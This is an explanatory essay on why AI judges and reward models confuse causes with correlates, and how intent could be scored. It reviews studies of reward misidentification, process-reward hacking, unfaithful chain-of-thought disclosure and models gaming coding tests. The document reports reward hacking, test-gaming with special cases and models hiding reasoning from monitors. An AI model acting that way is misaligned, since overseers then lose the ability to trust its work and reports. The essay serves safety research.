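| Practice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | **5** |
| Neat homework | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | **5.5** |
| Answer key | 2.9 | −0.1 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

With no weight on the judge (λ = 0), the tutor hands out the answer key. At λ = 2 it assigns practice, as the designer hoped, and at λ = 4 it tidies the homework. The tutor assigns practice only when λ is between about 1.73 and 3, because a smaller weight doesn't deter cheating and a larger one lets the judge's false belief override the evidence from the scores.

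A more effective way to cheat narrows this range. If the answer key raised the score by more than 4.4 points instead of 3, and nothing else changed, no value of λ would make practice the best plan. As the designer increased λ, the tutor would switch directly from handing out the key to tidying homework. A judge who knew that neatness has no effect on understanding would rate tidying at −0.5. The upper limit on λ would then disappear, and the designer could make λ as large as needed to deter the tutor from handing out the key.

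## How well human and AI judges separate causes from correlates

In practice the judge is often a reward model, which learns to score answers by training on people's choices between pairs of answers. Its data show which answers people preferred but not why, so it starts in much the same position as the judge who has only past data.

### Reward models that learn the wrong cause

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of this problem. The researchers used three simulated robot tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. Each task had a known true reward, which they used to label the better of two recorded attempts. They trained a reward model on 52,326 of these comparisons, then trained one robot to maximize the learned reward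 and another to maximize the true one.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of robot trained on learned reward | Success of robot trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the robot that did worse, so the training had worked and the problem was in the reward model.

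The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In the recorded attempts, faster joint movement was correlated with slightly higher reward, and the reward model learned to reward speed. This is the neat-homework mistake, because speed did not cause success. It also involves some extremal Goodhart, because the robot moved its joints much faster than in any recorded attempt.

The feeding robot failed for a different reason. The distance between spoon and mouth does matter, but nearly all the recorded attempts approached the patient from the front. The reward model therefore learned to reward a smaller signed difference in position instead of a smaller distance, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. A judge can thus identify the right cause and still be wrong about how it works. Removing the irrelevant variables from the reward model's input greatly improved the reaching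 robot but did not help the feeding one.

Tien and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy on new comparisons poorly predicted how the robot would behave. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behavior than others with 98.5%. The new comparisons came from the same kind of attempts as the training data, but a robot that maximizes the reward searches for attempts of a different kind.

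### Where causal labels come from

Researchers have since tried to train reward models that respond only to causes of quality, which requires a way to tell those causes from everything else.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method in which a language model lists the attributes that should determine the quality of an answer, such as factuality and relevance. The language model then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one attribute, changing as little else as possible, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. The researchers also pair two answers with an unrelated question and label them a tie. Because neither answer is useful for that question, the reward model learns not to give credit for remaining differences such as length and formatting, and nobody has to list these irrelevant attributes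 in advance.

On RewardBench, a test in which reward models pick the better of two answers, Crome raised accuracy from 81.2% to 87.8% for a model built on Google's Gemma-2-9B. Accuracy rose by more than eight points in each of the safety, reasoning and difficult-chat categories, but fell from 97.9% to 97.5% on ordinary chat. When a smaller language model, Gemma-3-27B, supplied the attributes and rewrites, Crome still reached 85.2%, compared with 80.6% for ordinary training.

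Srivastava and colleagues take the second result as a sign that the method does more than pass on the labelling model's knowledge. But a smaller model can also recognize that facts matter more than formatting. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the labelling model is wrong about the causes. A labelling model that treated neatness as a cause of understanding would write tidy and untidy versions of a lesson, label the tidy one better, and train the reward model to make the same mistake.

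*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model, CausalRM, on ordinary human preferences without additional causal labels. CausalRM splits its internal representation of an answer into two parts. The final score can use only one part, called causal, which is limited in how much information it carries. A second predictor is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, while the representation is adjusted to make those predictions fail. Both parts together must still be enough to reconstruct the original representation, so the model can't just discard information.

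To test CausalRM, the researchers planted a correlate in the training data by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. If they chose which answers got the phrase independently, then whenever just one answer in a pair had it, that answer was the preferred one about 94% of the time (0.64 ÷ 0.68). In the test data, they added the phrase to 30% of both preferred and rejected answers. Compared with training and testing without the planted phrase, accuracy was 11.4 points lower for an ordinary reward model but only 1.7 points lower for CausalRM.

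It isn't clear why CausalRM did so well. The phrase predicted preferences in training, and nothing in the labels marked it as irrelevant. The training objective rewards the "causal" part of the representation for keeping whatever predicts preferences and penalizes the other part for keeping it, so it seems to favour putting the phrase in the "causal" part, where it doesn't belong. The limit on information may have helped. "Causal" is the researchers' name for that part, and preference data alone cannot establish that its contents are causes.

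The paper's mathematics results also support the earlier finding about accuracy. Before reinforcement learning, the language model solved 66.9% of problems. An ordinary reward model picked the better solution in 67.9% of pairs, and the language model solved 67.8% of problems after training against it. A competing method called InfoRM picked the better solution in 66.1% of pairs, but training against it reduced the share of problems solved to 48.0%. CausalRM had an accuracy of 70.1%, and training against it raised the share to 74.0%. Judges that differ by about two points on a fixed test can therefore produce agents that differ by about twenty.

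Both methods aim to identify what causes an answer to deserve a high rating, not to forecast what a plan will do. A reward model might correctly learn that teachers approve of plans that are clear, relevant and factually accurate, but the neat-homework plan can be all three whether or not it would work.

### Recalling causes and inferring them

Language models increasingly act as judges, and they have extensive knowledge of ordinary causes and effects. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes retrieving causal knowledge that is already in the model or its prompt from deducing causal knowledge that may be new. A judge can recall that practice helps students learn, but for an unfamiliar task it has to infer the causes from the available evidence.

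Jin and colleagues built the benchmark CLadder in 2023 to test formal causal reasoning. A program generates a causal graph and some probabilities, then turns them into a story with a yes-or-no question about an observation, an intervention or a counterfactual. Some versions replace the ordinary nouns with nonsense words so that a model can't rely on what it knows about the subject. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that each question supplies all the information needed to answer it. That includes the causal graph, which a judge of real plans seldom has.

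Early language models scored only slightly better than chance on the CLadder benchmark, while current reasoning models regularly exceed 90%. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) doubt that these high scores show causal reasoning. They generated 9,866 new questions and trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on superficial features of the text. It answered 87% correctly.

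Many questions about interventions give the probability of X with and without Y, then ask whether setting Y would make X more likely. Comparing the two probabilities almost always gives the right answer. Someone who confused observing with intervening would therefore still answer almost all of these questions correctly, even though that confusion is what causes causal Goodhart failures.

When Clarke and colleagues also deleted the causal graph and the background conditions, which are needed to determine the answers, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Four older open models that had probably never seen CLadder scored between 52% and 64% at first, and all scored above 80% after training on 2,000 examples. Models that did well on CLadder did no better than chance on CounterBench, a newer benchmark with similar questions. Clarke and colleagues conclude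 that the models most likely learned patterns in the program's questions from copies of CLadder in their training data. The models may still be able to reason about causes in other settings, but a high CLadder score is no reason to trust one as a judge.

Corr2Cause, another early benchmark, tests whether models can infer causal relationships from statements about correlations. This is closer to the position of a judge who has only past data. According to *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025), most language models did badly in the original tests. Models with extra training on the benchmark did well on familiar questions but failed when researchers merely relabelled the variables. The paper uses reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, as a more promising approach.

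### Models that can run experiments

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on problems where the models had to collect the evidence themselves. In the harder part of the benchmark, something has reduced the output of a simulated system such as a greenhouse or a data centre. The model can choose among about 25 controls and has 15 experiments to find a repair. The names and units are realistic, but the researchers assigned each control's causal role at random, so knowing about real greenhouses is little help.

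A model passes if its repair achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement and its causal explanation is mostly right. On 54 problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 43% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 32%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 17%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models each passed less than 4% of the time.

Many models did far better when the researchers told them which causal question to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96% of the simpler yes-or-no questions right, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 98%. This is encouraging for judges, because a judge reviewing a submitted plan already knows the question, which is whether changing a particular variable will improve the goal. But the models could request data from interventions before they answered, which a judge with only past data cannot do. GPT-6 Astra was an exception to the pattern, getting 62% of the yes-or-no questions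 right despite having the best record on repairs, so success at one kind of causal task doesn't guarantee success at the other.

One of the nine types of repair problem, the "surrogate trap", closely resembles the answer key. In it, one control improves the reported outcome but not the true objective, which the model never observes. The table gives the share of problems in which the recommended repair worked, whether or not the explanation was right.

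| Type of problem | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A control changes only the reported outcome | 78% | 72% | 72% |
| A correlate of the outcome looks like a cause | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Two independent causes both need fixing | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 6% | 0% | 0% |

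The models avoided the trap fairly often but were less reliable when an ordinary correlate looked like a cause. The two OpenAI models attempted only six problems of each type, three times each, so small differences between their figures mean little. Claude attempted 60 problems of each type.

The last two rows are more worrying for a judge, because all three models nearly always failed when a good repair had to combine two causes or treat different cases differently. Real teaching plans often do both, for instance by giving extra practice to students who lack confidence and harder problems to those who are bored.

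Chen and colleagues also found that models almost always recommended a working repair once they had tried one. The hard part was finding a plan worth trying, because the results made a good plan easy to recognize. A judge who must approve a plan before it is tried doesn't have those results to rely on.

### Steps that score well without better reasoning

A judge that is accurate on ordinary plans can still fail once an agent trains against it. The clearest recent evidence comes from process reward models, which score individual steps. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained small language models to solve mathematics problems. In one version, a program rewarded correct final answers. In another, the reward was the product of a process reward model's scores for each step.

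The language model with 1.5 billion parameters did much worse when trained with step scores than when trained on final answers. It solved 14.2% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test, compared with 39.8%, and 31.2% of easier school problems, compared with 71.1%. During training on a set of hard problems, the step scores rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed almost flat.

The researchers then scored the solutions with a second process reward model that had not been used in training. They compared the result with that of their own method, VeriGate, which uses step scores only when every attempt at a problem has failed.

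| Training method | Score from the judge used in training | Score from the other judge | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

The first method more than doubled the score from the judge used in training, but the other judge rated its solutions much lower, and the share of correct answers barely changed. The second judge is also a fallible model, so its low scores don't prove that the reasoning was bad. But together with the nearly unchanged share of correct answers, they suggest that the language model had learned to produce what one particular judge scored highly.

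Wrong solutions that received high scores tended to be longer than other wrong solutions, with more steps and more frequent use of certain stylistic words. A process reward model may have learned that careful solutions tend to have these features, but an agent can add them without solving the problem more carefully.

Training on step scores did not always do damage. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 61.0% of MATH-500 after training on step scores and 61.7% after training on final answers. Size may not be the reason, because the researchers trained the larger model with a method that changes only a small set of added weights. Step scores helped when the researchers trained the small model only on 2,969 problems where all its attempts had previously failed. It then solved 36.4% of MATH-500, compared with 20.0% after training with rewards for final answers. Final answers had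 given the model almost nothing to learn from on such problems, so step scores were useful even though the judge was flawed.

VeriGate builds on this by scoring attempts on their final answers whenever some attempts at a problem succeed and others fail. When all fail, it compares their step scores. If every attempt gains the same bonus for a wordy style, the comparison cancels it out. If only some attempts are wordy, the bonus still counts, so the judge's bias can affect training.

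This arrangement depends on a trustworthy check of the final result, which is available in mathematics but not to the tutor's designer. The answer key would produce higher test scores, and the judge's assessment of the steps would never affect the decision.

Agrawal and colleagues also found that the process reward model's scores matched the correctness of solutions reasonably well on MATH-500 but poorly on a harder collection of problems, where many correct solutions received low scores. Designers most need a judge on hard problems, where they cannot easily check the work themselves.

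### Human raters

A reward model that learned perfectly from people's ratings would reproduce the raters' mistakes. Even the annotators in Uesato and colleagues' school mathematics experiment often disagreed, and a teaching plan is harder to judge because it has no reference solution.

Tien and colleagues simulated raters with different human weaknesses. One chose with some randomness, so close calls could go either way. Another gave less weight to the early part of an attempt. A third skipped pairs in which both attempts were poor, and a fourth gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Robots trained on these raters' choices generally performed worse than robots trained on a perfect rater's. With the random rater and the one who skipped poor pairs, the reward model was at least as accurate on new comparisons as with the perfect rater, so the usual accuracy check did not reveal the problem.

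They also tested what happens when a reward model lacks information about something that raters care about. In the feeding task, raters wanted the food to reach the patient's mouth. When the reward model had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4% of the time. With full information, it succeeded 97.3% of the time. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without any information about the food. The failures therefore came from the reward model's missing information, since the robot could do the task without that information when its reward was right.

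One experiment used simulated raters with known flaws, and the annotators in the mathematics experiment looked for arithmetic errors. Neither experiment measured how people rate a plan when they lack evidence about its effects.

### Plans that favour a judge and plans that don't

A judge is most likely to be right about a plan that relies on one or two familiar causal facts. For example, a language model can probably rate the plan "Give the students more practice" from what it has read about teaching. Longer causal chains give the judge more opportunities to go wrong. If a judge were right about each link 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get every link right in 81% of two-link plans but only 48% of seven-link plans.

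Judging is harder in new domains because recalled facts may not apply. ACED assigns causal roles at random, so much more depends on experiments, which even the best models often failed to use well. A judge may also not know which combination of causes a plan relies on if it could never have devised the plan itself. If it instead rewards the features that good plans usually have, an agent can learn to supply those features.

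None of these studies directly tests whether a judge of plans can separate causes from correlates. Crome and CausalRM judge finished answers. CLadder supplies the causal graph, ACED tests agents that can experiment, and the process reward models score steps in a proof or calculation, and those steps don't change anything in the outside world.

ACED's simulated systems could provide a more direct test. Researchers could show a judge only past observations and two proposed repairs, one that acts on a cause and one that acts on an equally strong correlate, and count how often the judge picks the right one. They could check each choice against the true effects of both repairs, which the simulator can calculate. They could then train an agent to write plans for that judge and measure the judge's accuracy again on the plans the agent learns to submit.

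## Whether the stated reasons are the operative ones

Even a judge who knew exactly what causes understanding would have to rely on the plan that the tutor submits. The plan gives the tutor's stated reason for its choice, but the designer cares about the operative reason, the one on which the tutor's behaviour causally depends. If the judge scores the stated reason because the operative one can't be observed, the stated reason becomes a metric for the operative reason, which is the goal.

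Normally the tutor's operative reason influences what it writes, and what it writes determines the rating J. A tutor that picks its words to please the judge can change J without changing its operative reason. This is the intermediary case in Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy, so scoring intentions can produce causal Goodhart in the rating of intentions itself.

Suppose 100 tutors write plans before anyone scores the plans. Seventy intend to assign practice and say so. Thirty intend to hand out the answer key, and of these, 24 admit it and 6 claim they will assign practice. A judge who trusts the plans to assign practice is right in 70 cases out of 76, or 92% of the time. Once the designer starts rewarding such plans, the 24 who admitted their intention learn to write them too. All 100 plans then look alike, so a judge who trusts them is right 70% of the time. That percentage will keep falling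 if training continues, because handing out the answer key under a false plan earns a reward of 2.9, while honestly assigning practice earns 1.

If the judge can see the tutor hand out the answer key, the false plan fails, but the judge didn't need the plan to catch it. A stated reason adds most when the visible action fits more than one motive, as with the two tutors that both assign practice although only one would use an unlocked answer key. A false statement is also least likely to be caught in these cases, because nothing the judge can see contradicts it.

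*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) describes the same problem in systems that combine a check on results, a reward model and a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning. Together these form a new reward function, which is still imperfect. The reward model may generalize badly, and the monitor may miss reasoning that the agent has disguised. The agent still maximizes the reward it gets, as it always did, though one can describe it as an adversary of its monitor.

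### Agents that want good evaluations

Critics of approval-directed agents have a more general objection. Suppose designers want an AI system to make diamonds. They build an actor, which proposes plans, and a grader, which estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce, and they succeed in making the actor want high grades. The critics call this grader optimization. The actor wants to make diamonds only when that is the easiest way to get a high estimate. If a plan would trick the grader into an enormous estimate, the actor prefers it to one that makes a decent number of real diamonds. It searches for such tricks even though the designers gave it exactly the motivation they intended.

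The critics compare a child who wants to work hard with one who wants to do whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard. The first child also compares plans and sometimes misjudges them, but he doesn't want to misjudge them. The second gains from every mistake he can find in his mother's judgment, and replacing her with a wiser judge doesn't change what he wants. This problem is different from interfering with a real judge, because the judge need not exist. An agent could look for plans that Einstein would have overrated.

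The problem gets worse when the agent has more plans to choose from. Suppose a judge's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the practice plan is worth 3 units of understanding and is rated 3. Among 100 worthless plans, the highest rating will average about 2.5, so practice usually wins. Among 1,000, it will average about 3.2, which is above practice's 3. An agent that understands its judge can look for the errors directly, which can work better than sampling at random. The critics accept that the danger is small when the agent has only a few possible actions, or when the judge approves only plans from a fixed list, but they think actions as rich as a three-paragraph description already leave room for serious exploits.

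Defenders of approval reply that instilling a value directly can fail in a similar way. If an agent holds a picture of diamonds in front of the camera, and trainers mistake them for real diamonds and reward it, the agent may come to value pictures. It would then pursue them as single-mindedly as the other agent pursues grades. Defenders also say that a grader only has to be too good for this particular agent to fool. It can examine the reasoning behind a plan and the agent's training history as well as the plan itself. If the designers don't know whether they would prefer diamonds or sapphires, the grader can favour a plan that helps them find out.

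The critics answer that an agent with a slightly wrong value has no motive to make it more wrong, while an agent that wants grades has a motive to find every flaw in the grader. The two sides have not settled which kind of agent would be easier to build safely. For an intent term, though, the reply about examining the agent's reasoning assumes what is in question, because reading the reasoning makes a judge harder to fool only if that reasoning produced the plan.

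The objection is also about what an agent wants, but grading an agent during training doesn't necessarily make it want grades. A tutor trained on S = M + λJ might come to care about understanding, ratings, or something else that earned reward. A defender could accept the critics' claims about grade-seeking agents and still hope that scoring reasons in training would instil good ones. That hope depends on how closely the reasons a model writes down match the ones it acts on, and on how training affects both.

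### How often models disclose what changed their answers

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary language, before they answer. Researchers can test whether it reveals an operative reason by asking a multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint toward a particular answer the second time. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

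In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters. Young asked each model 498 questions on academic subjects, both without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint. These included a user's suggested answer, information about how a grader would mark the question, and information that the model had obtained unethically. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, more than a quarter of the runs with a hint.

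Models acknowledged hints at rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They mentioned hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time and sycophantic hints, which invite the model to agree with somebody, 53.9% of the time. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Young took the design from a 2025 study by Chen and others (a separate project from ACED), which found rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

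These percentages depend heavily on the classification method. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For sycophantic hints, some of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. Young also counted keywords and found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. Young suggests that models recognize the influence of a hint and suppress mention of it in what they tell the user. A simpler explanation is that a final answer to a multiple-choice question is short and leaves out most of the reasoning.

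A missing acknowledgment doesn't always mean that the stated reasoning is false, either. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also argues that checking for particular words can mislead in the other direction, because a model may mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning. Suppose a professor's suggestion leads a model to examine option C first, and it finds a sound argument for C. That argument supports the answer, even though the model might not have found it without the suggestion. Whether the chain of thought gives the operative reason depends on whether we are asking why the model accepted C or why it considered C.

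Another method is to alter the chain of thought and see whether the final answer changes. According to Young, Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models by cutting their reasoning short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing it. If corrupting the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model was probably not relying on it. The answers depended on the written reasoning considerably more in some tasks than in others. A judge who has checked that a model relies on its written reasoning in mathematics therefore can't assume the same about its teaching plans.

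Disclosure rates are lowest in the situation most like the tutor's. Young reports that when Chen and others used reinforcement learning to reward models for exploiting hints, the models exploited them more often but disclosed this less than 2% of the time. If the tutor's judge relied entirely on disclosure to catch the answer key, the penalty would have to exceed 2.1 to deter cheating with the one of Young's models that disclosed most often, 4.8 with the one that disclosed least often, and 95 at a disclosure rate of 2%. Using a hint in a quiz is different from planning to cheat, so these figures only illustrate how much the required penalty depends on the disclosure rate.

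The chain of thought can still be useful for monitoring when disclosure is low. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that the text can be highly informative even if it isn't a faithful record of the model's computation, as long as it correlates with the behaviour that matters for safety. That standard is reasonable for someone who only reads the text, but an agent can break the correlation once its reward depends on the text.

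### What happens when training scores the reasoning

Young's tests didn't penalize models for mentioning a hint, but an intent term would. Penalizing a model for writing down a plan to cheat can teach it to cheat without writing the plan down. In the loan experiment, a model kept nationality out of its visible summaries and still passed the information on, so acceptable text doesn't guarantee that the reasoning behind it is acceptable.

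For this reason OpenAI tries not to show the chain of thought to the graders it uses in reinforcement learning. These graders are language models that score records of what a model did, and the scores help determine the model's reward. If they also score the reasoning, a model may learn to write whatever reasoning scores well. OpenAI would then lose one of its main ways of detecting misbehaviour, both in training and after release.

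OpenAI has not always kept to this. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's admission that graders saw the chain of thought during some of the training of its recent models. OpenAI also presented evidence that this had not damaged its ability to monitor the models, and Redwood, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed. So a limited amount of accidental grading does not necessarily destroy the chain of thought's value as evidence. But the accident is a weak test of an intent term, which would put pressure on the reasoning deliberately and throughout training.

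A designer could instead read the reasoning and leave it out of the reward. The tutor would then gain nothing from a false plan during training, so its plans would probably stay more informative. But the designer would have a monitor rather than an intent term, and the tutor would still earn 2.9 points from the answer key until somebody noticed and acted. If the designer discards every tutor whose reasoning looks bad, that again selects for reasoning that looks good, though far more slowly than training would.

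### Good answers with bad reasoning

Azarbal and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini only on honest solutions to programming problems, and it became more likely to cheat. Their experiment, reported in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, suggests that training responds to more than results, so even a designer with a perfect measure of results could not ignore reasons altogether.

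Each problem came with several tests, one of which was wrong. An honest program would fail that test, but a cheating program could pass it by treating the test's input as a special case. The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if it had to use special cases, and it cheated 28% of the time. They generated ten solutions to each problem, selected honest ones, and used another language model to help filter out any remaining cheats. Azarbal also looked through many of the solutions and removed two or three cheats the filter had missed. This left 146 examples, each with the model's reasoning and its honest program.

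The researchers then trained GPT-4o-mini to imitate these examples, but deleted the instruction that had encouraged cheating. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more often than the original. When they left the instruction in during training, the model cheated less often.

The likely explanation is that the reasoning in the examples still showed the influence of the deleted instruction. The model mentioned the tests in half of its chains of thought, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test gave 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the mistake, considered adding a special case to get around it, and then wrote a correct program. Training on such examples taught the model to think about gaming the tests when nobody had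 asked it to, and it sometimes gamed them on new problems.

The examples might also have carried a hidden trace of the instruction that only a closely related model could detect, an effect known as subliminal learning. To check, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's examples. GPT-4o cheated more than before. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated often to begin with, cheated less, probably because they already reasoned about the tests and were now trained on many cases that ended honestly. But every model cheated more after training without the instruction than after training with it, so a trace that only GPT-4o-mini could detect can't be the whole explanation.

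Azarbal and colleagues also report that training on honest examples without the instruction to cheat produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on examples that all cheated. One reader objected that this comparison is misleading because the ordinary training kept the instruction, so it may have taught the model to follow instructions more than to cheat.

The experiment also covers only one programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers did not train a model on the programs without the reasoning, which would have shown more directly whether the reasoning was responsible. They say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

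Alex Turner, who first suggested that perfect labels might still lead a model astray, takes the result as support for his view that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it. A commenter pointed out that this view combines two claims. The first, which the experiment mainly tests, is that training on a written line of reasoning makes a model more likely to write similar reasoning, and this is clearly true. The second is that training also strengthens the unwritten computation that originally produced the answer. This may or may not happen, since training favours whatever change makes the same words most likely.

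Even a perfect measure of understanding might not be enough to train the tutor well. A tutor that considers the answer key every week but always decides on practice would earn full reward, and might learn to keep considering the key. The experiment is evidence for caring about reasons, but it didn't score them. Azarbal recognized that the results could suggest training models against a monitor that looks for suspicious intentions, which many safety researchers regard as forbidden because it teaches models to hide those intentions.

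A milder remedy is to choose examples whose reasoning never mentions the tests. Azarbal predicted that halving the share of examples that mention the tests would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in the other models. This still selects for what the model writes, but only once, on examples the model produced before anyone was judging its reasoning.

### Inferring intentions from behaviour

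A judge who can't trust the tutor's words can change something in the tutor's environment and watch what it does. Ward and colleagues use this idea in a second definition of intention, which needs no access to the agent's beliefs or utility. The test in their subjective definition is whether guaranteeing an outcome would make another action as good in the agent's own estimation, while the test in the behavioural one is whether the agent actually acts differently when someone guarantees the outcome.

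Let M now stand for the causal model of the agent's environment, and let Γ be a function that gives the policy the agent would follow in any altered version of it. In the unaltered environment the agent follows π = Γ(M). With the variables Y and settings W chosen as in the subjective definition, the agent behaviourally intends an outcome if

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y held in W at the values it takes under π)

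and no smaller Y or W would do.

This test can separate the tutor that wants high scores from the one that wants understanding, because the two behave differently once the tester guarantees the higher score. A judge of their plans could not tell them apart while the answer key was locked away.

| What the tester guarantees | Tutor that wants scores | Tutor that wants understanding |
|---|---|---|
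| Nothing | Assigns practice (1, against 0 for doing nothing) | Assigns practice (1, against 0) |
| Understanding rises by 3 | Does nothing (3, against 1 for practice) | Does nothing (3, against 1) |
| The score rises by 3 | Does nothing (3, against 1 for practice) | Assigns practice (1, against 0) |

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and subjective definitions agree under two conditions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning it follows a best policy under every intervention, and it must prefer its chosen policy to the alternative only when that policy is strictly better. The second condition matters when two policies tie. If a guarantee makes doing nothing exactly as good as assigning practice, the subjective definition counts the outcome as intended, but a tester would see no change in a tutor that kept assigning practice out of habit.

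The first illustration uses other researchers' earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. In the standard levels the coin is always at the far right. When an agent trained on these levels had a coin placed directly in front of it, it carried on to the right-hand end. Getting the coin therefore could not by itself explain why it ran there. A second agent had trained on levels with coins in many places. When the coin was right in front of it, this agent no longer headed for the end of the level, so by the behavioural definition it did intend to get the coin. Both agents would have looked equally good on the standard levels, where running to the far right also gets the coin.

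Ward and colleagues also tried the definition on the language model GPT-4. They described a situation, then added a sentence that guaranteed some outcome and checked whether the reply changed. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The change is evidence that GPT-4 intended its first reply to get the user to seek help.

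In a second test, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, and stopped if the user had already mentioned a banana. If the user mentioned an apple, it kept trying, so it did not intend the user to say "apple". The test also detected what GPT-4 intended as a means to an end. When the researchers told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the conversation towards monkeys first, and moved on to bananas once the user had said "monkey".

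### Where the behavioural test goes wrong

The third test of GPT-4 gave a more awkward result. A user asked for an English translation of French instructions for making C-4, an explosive. GPT-4 supplied it, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Because that sentence guaranteed the outcome that the user knew how to make C-4, the definition, applied naively, implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make it.

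Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations. The first is that the definition gets the case wrong, because GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the extra sentence named the explosive, much as Louis didn't recognize the pedestrian as his uncle. The second is that the definition may be right, because GPT-4 understood the instructions from the start and the mention of C-4 shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. The test can't distinguish between them because the added sentence both guaranteed an outcome and gave GPT-4 information, or at least drew its attention to something.

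The aspirin test has a milder version of this problem. Good medical advice is different once an ambulance is on its way, so a sensible adviser might change the reply regardless of what the first reply was meant to achieve. Language models can also react to small differences in wording. Ward and colleagues treated a reply as a change of policy if its meaning was different, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how far the idea of a policy applies to a language model. Their conversations with GPT-4 demonstrate the method but don't establish how reliable it is.

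The definition also applies too easily. A thermostat stops heating a room if somebody guarantees that the room will be warm, so by this definition it intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition can attribute intentions to anything that adapts to interventions, and say it is more appropriate for systems that one can better model as rational agents.

An agent may also recognize a test, and including the results in the reward would make this problem worse. If the tutor that wants scores can tell when a guarantee is part of a test, it can keep assigning practice and pass for the other tutor. Its behaviour in tests would then be one more measure it could manipulate. The tutor gives up more by faking behaviour than by faking a plan, since it loses 2 points by assigning practice it no longer needs, but a large enough λ would make that worthwhile.

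### What the tester needs to know

Ward and colleagues' method assumes that the tester and the agent share a causal model of the environment, and that the tester can make enough interventions. The tester has to know which variables to guarantee, but not whether practice works, because the tutor's reaction shows what the tutor expects from practice.

Suppose the tester has no variable for understanding and uses neat homework instead. When the tester guarantees neat homework, both tutors still assign practice, because neatness affects neither the score nor understanding. The tester would conclude that neither tutor is trying to teach. To avoid this mistake, the tester has to know that neatness is only an effect of understanding. A judge of plans needs to know the same causal fact to reject the neat-homework plan.

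The search takes longer when an agent has several reasons, because the tester may have to guarantee more than one outcome before the agent's behaviour changes. Ten possible outcomes give 1,023 combinations to try, before counting the settings in which each might hold. Ward and colleagues say checking every combination was infeasible even in CoinRun.

The guarantee must also change nothing else. A school could guarantee the tutor's score by promising every student full marks, but the students might then stop working, and the tutor that wants students to understand would face a different problem from the one the tester intended. A tester using a simulator can fix one variable and leave the other equations unchanged, but doing this in a real classroom requires a good understanding of what else the promise would affect.

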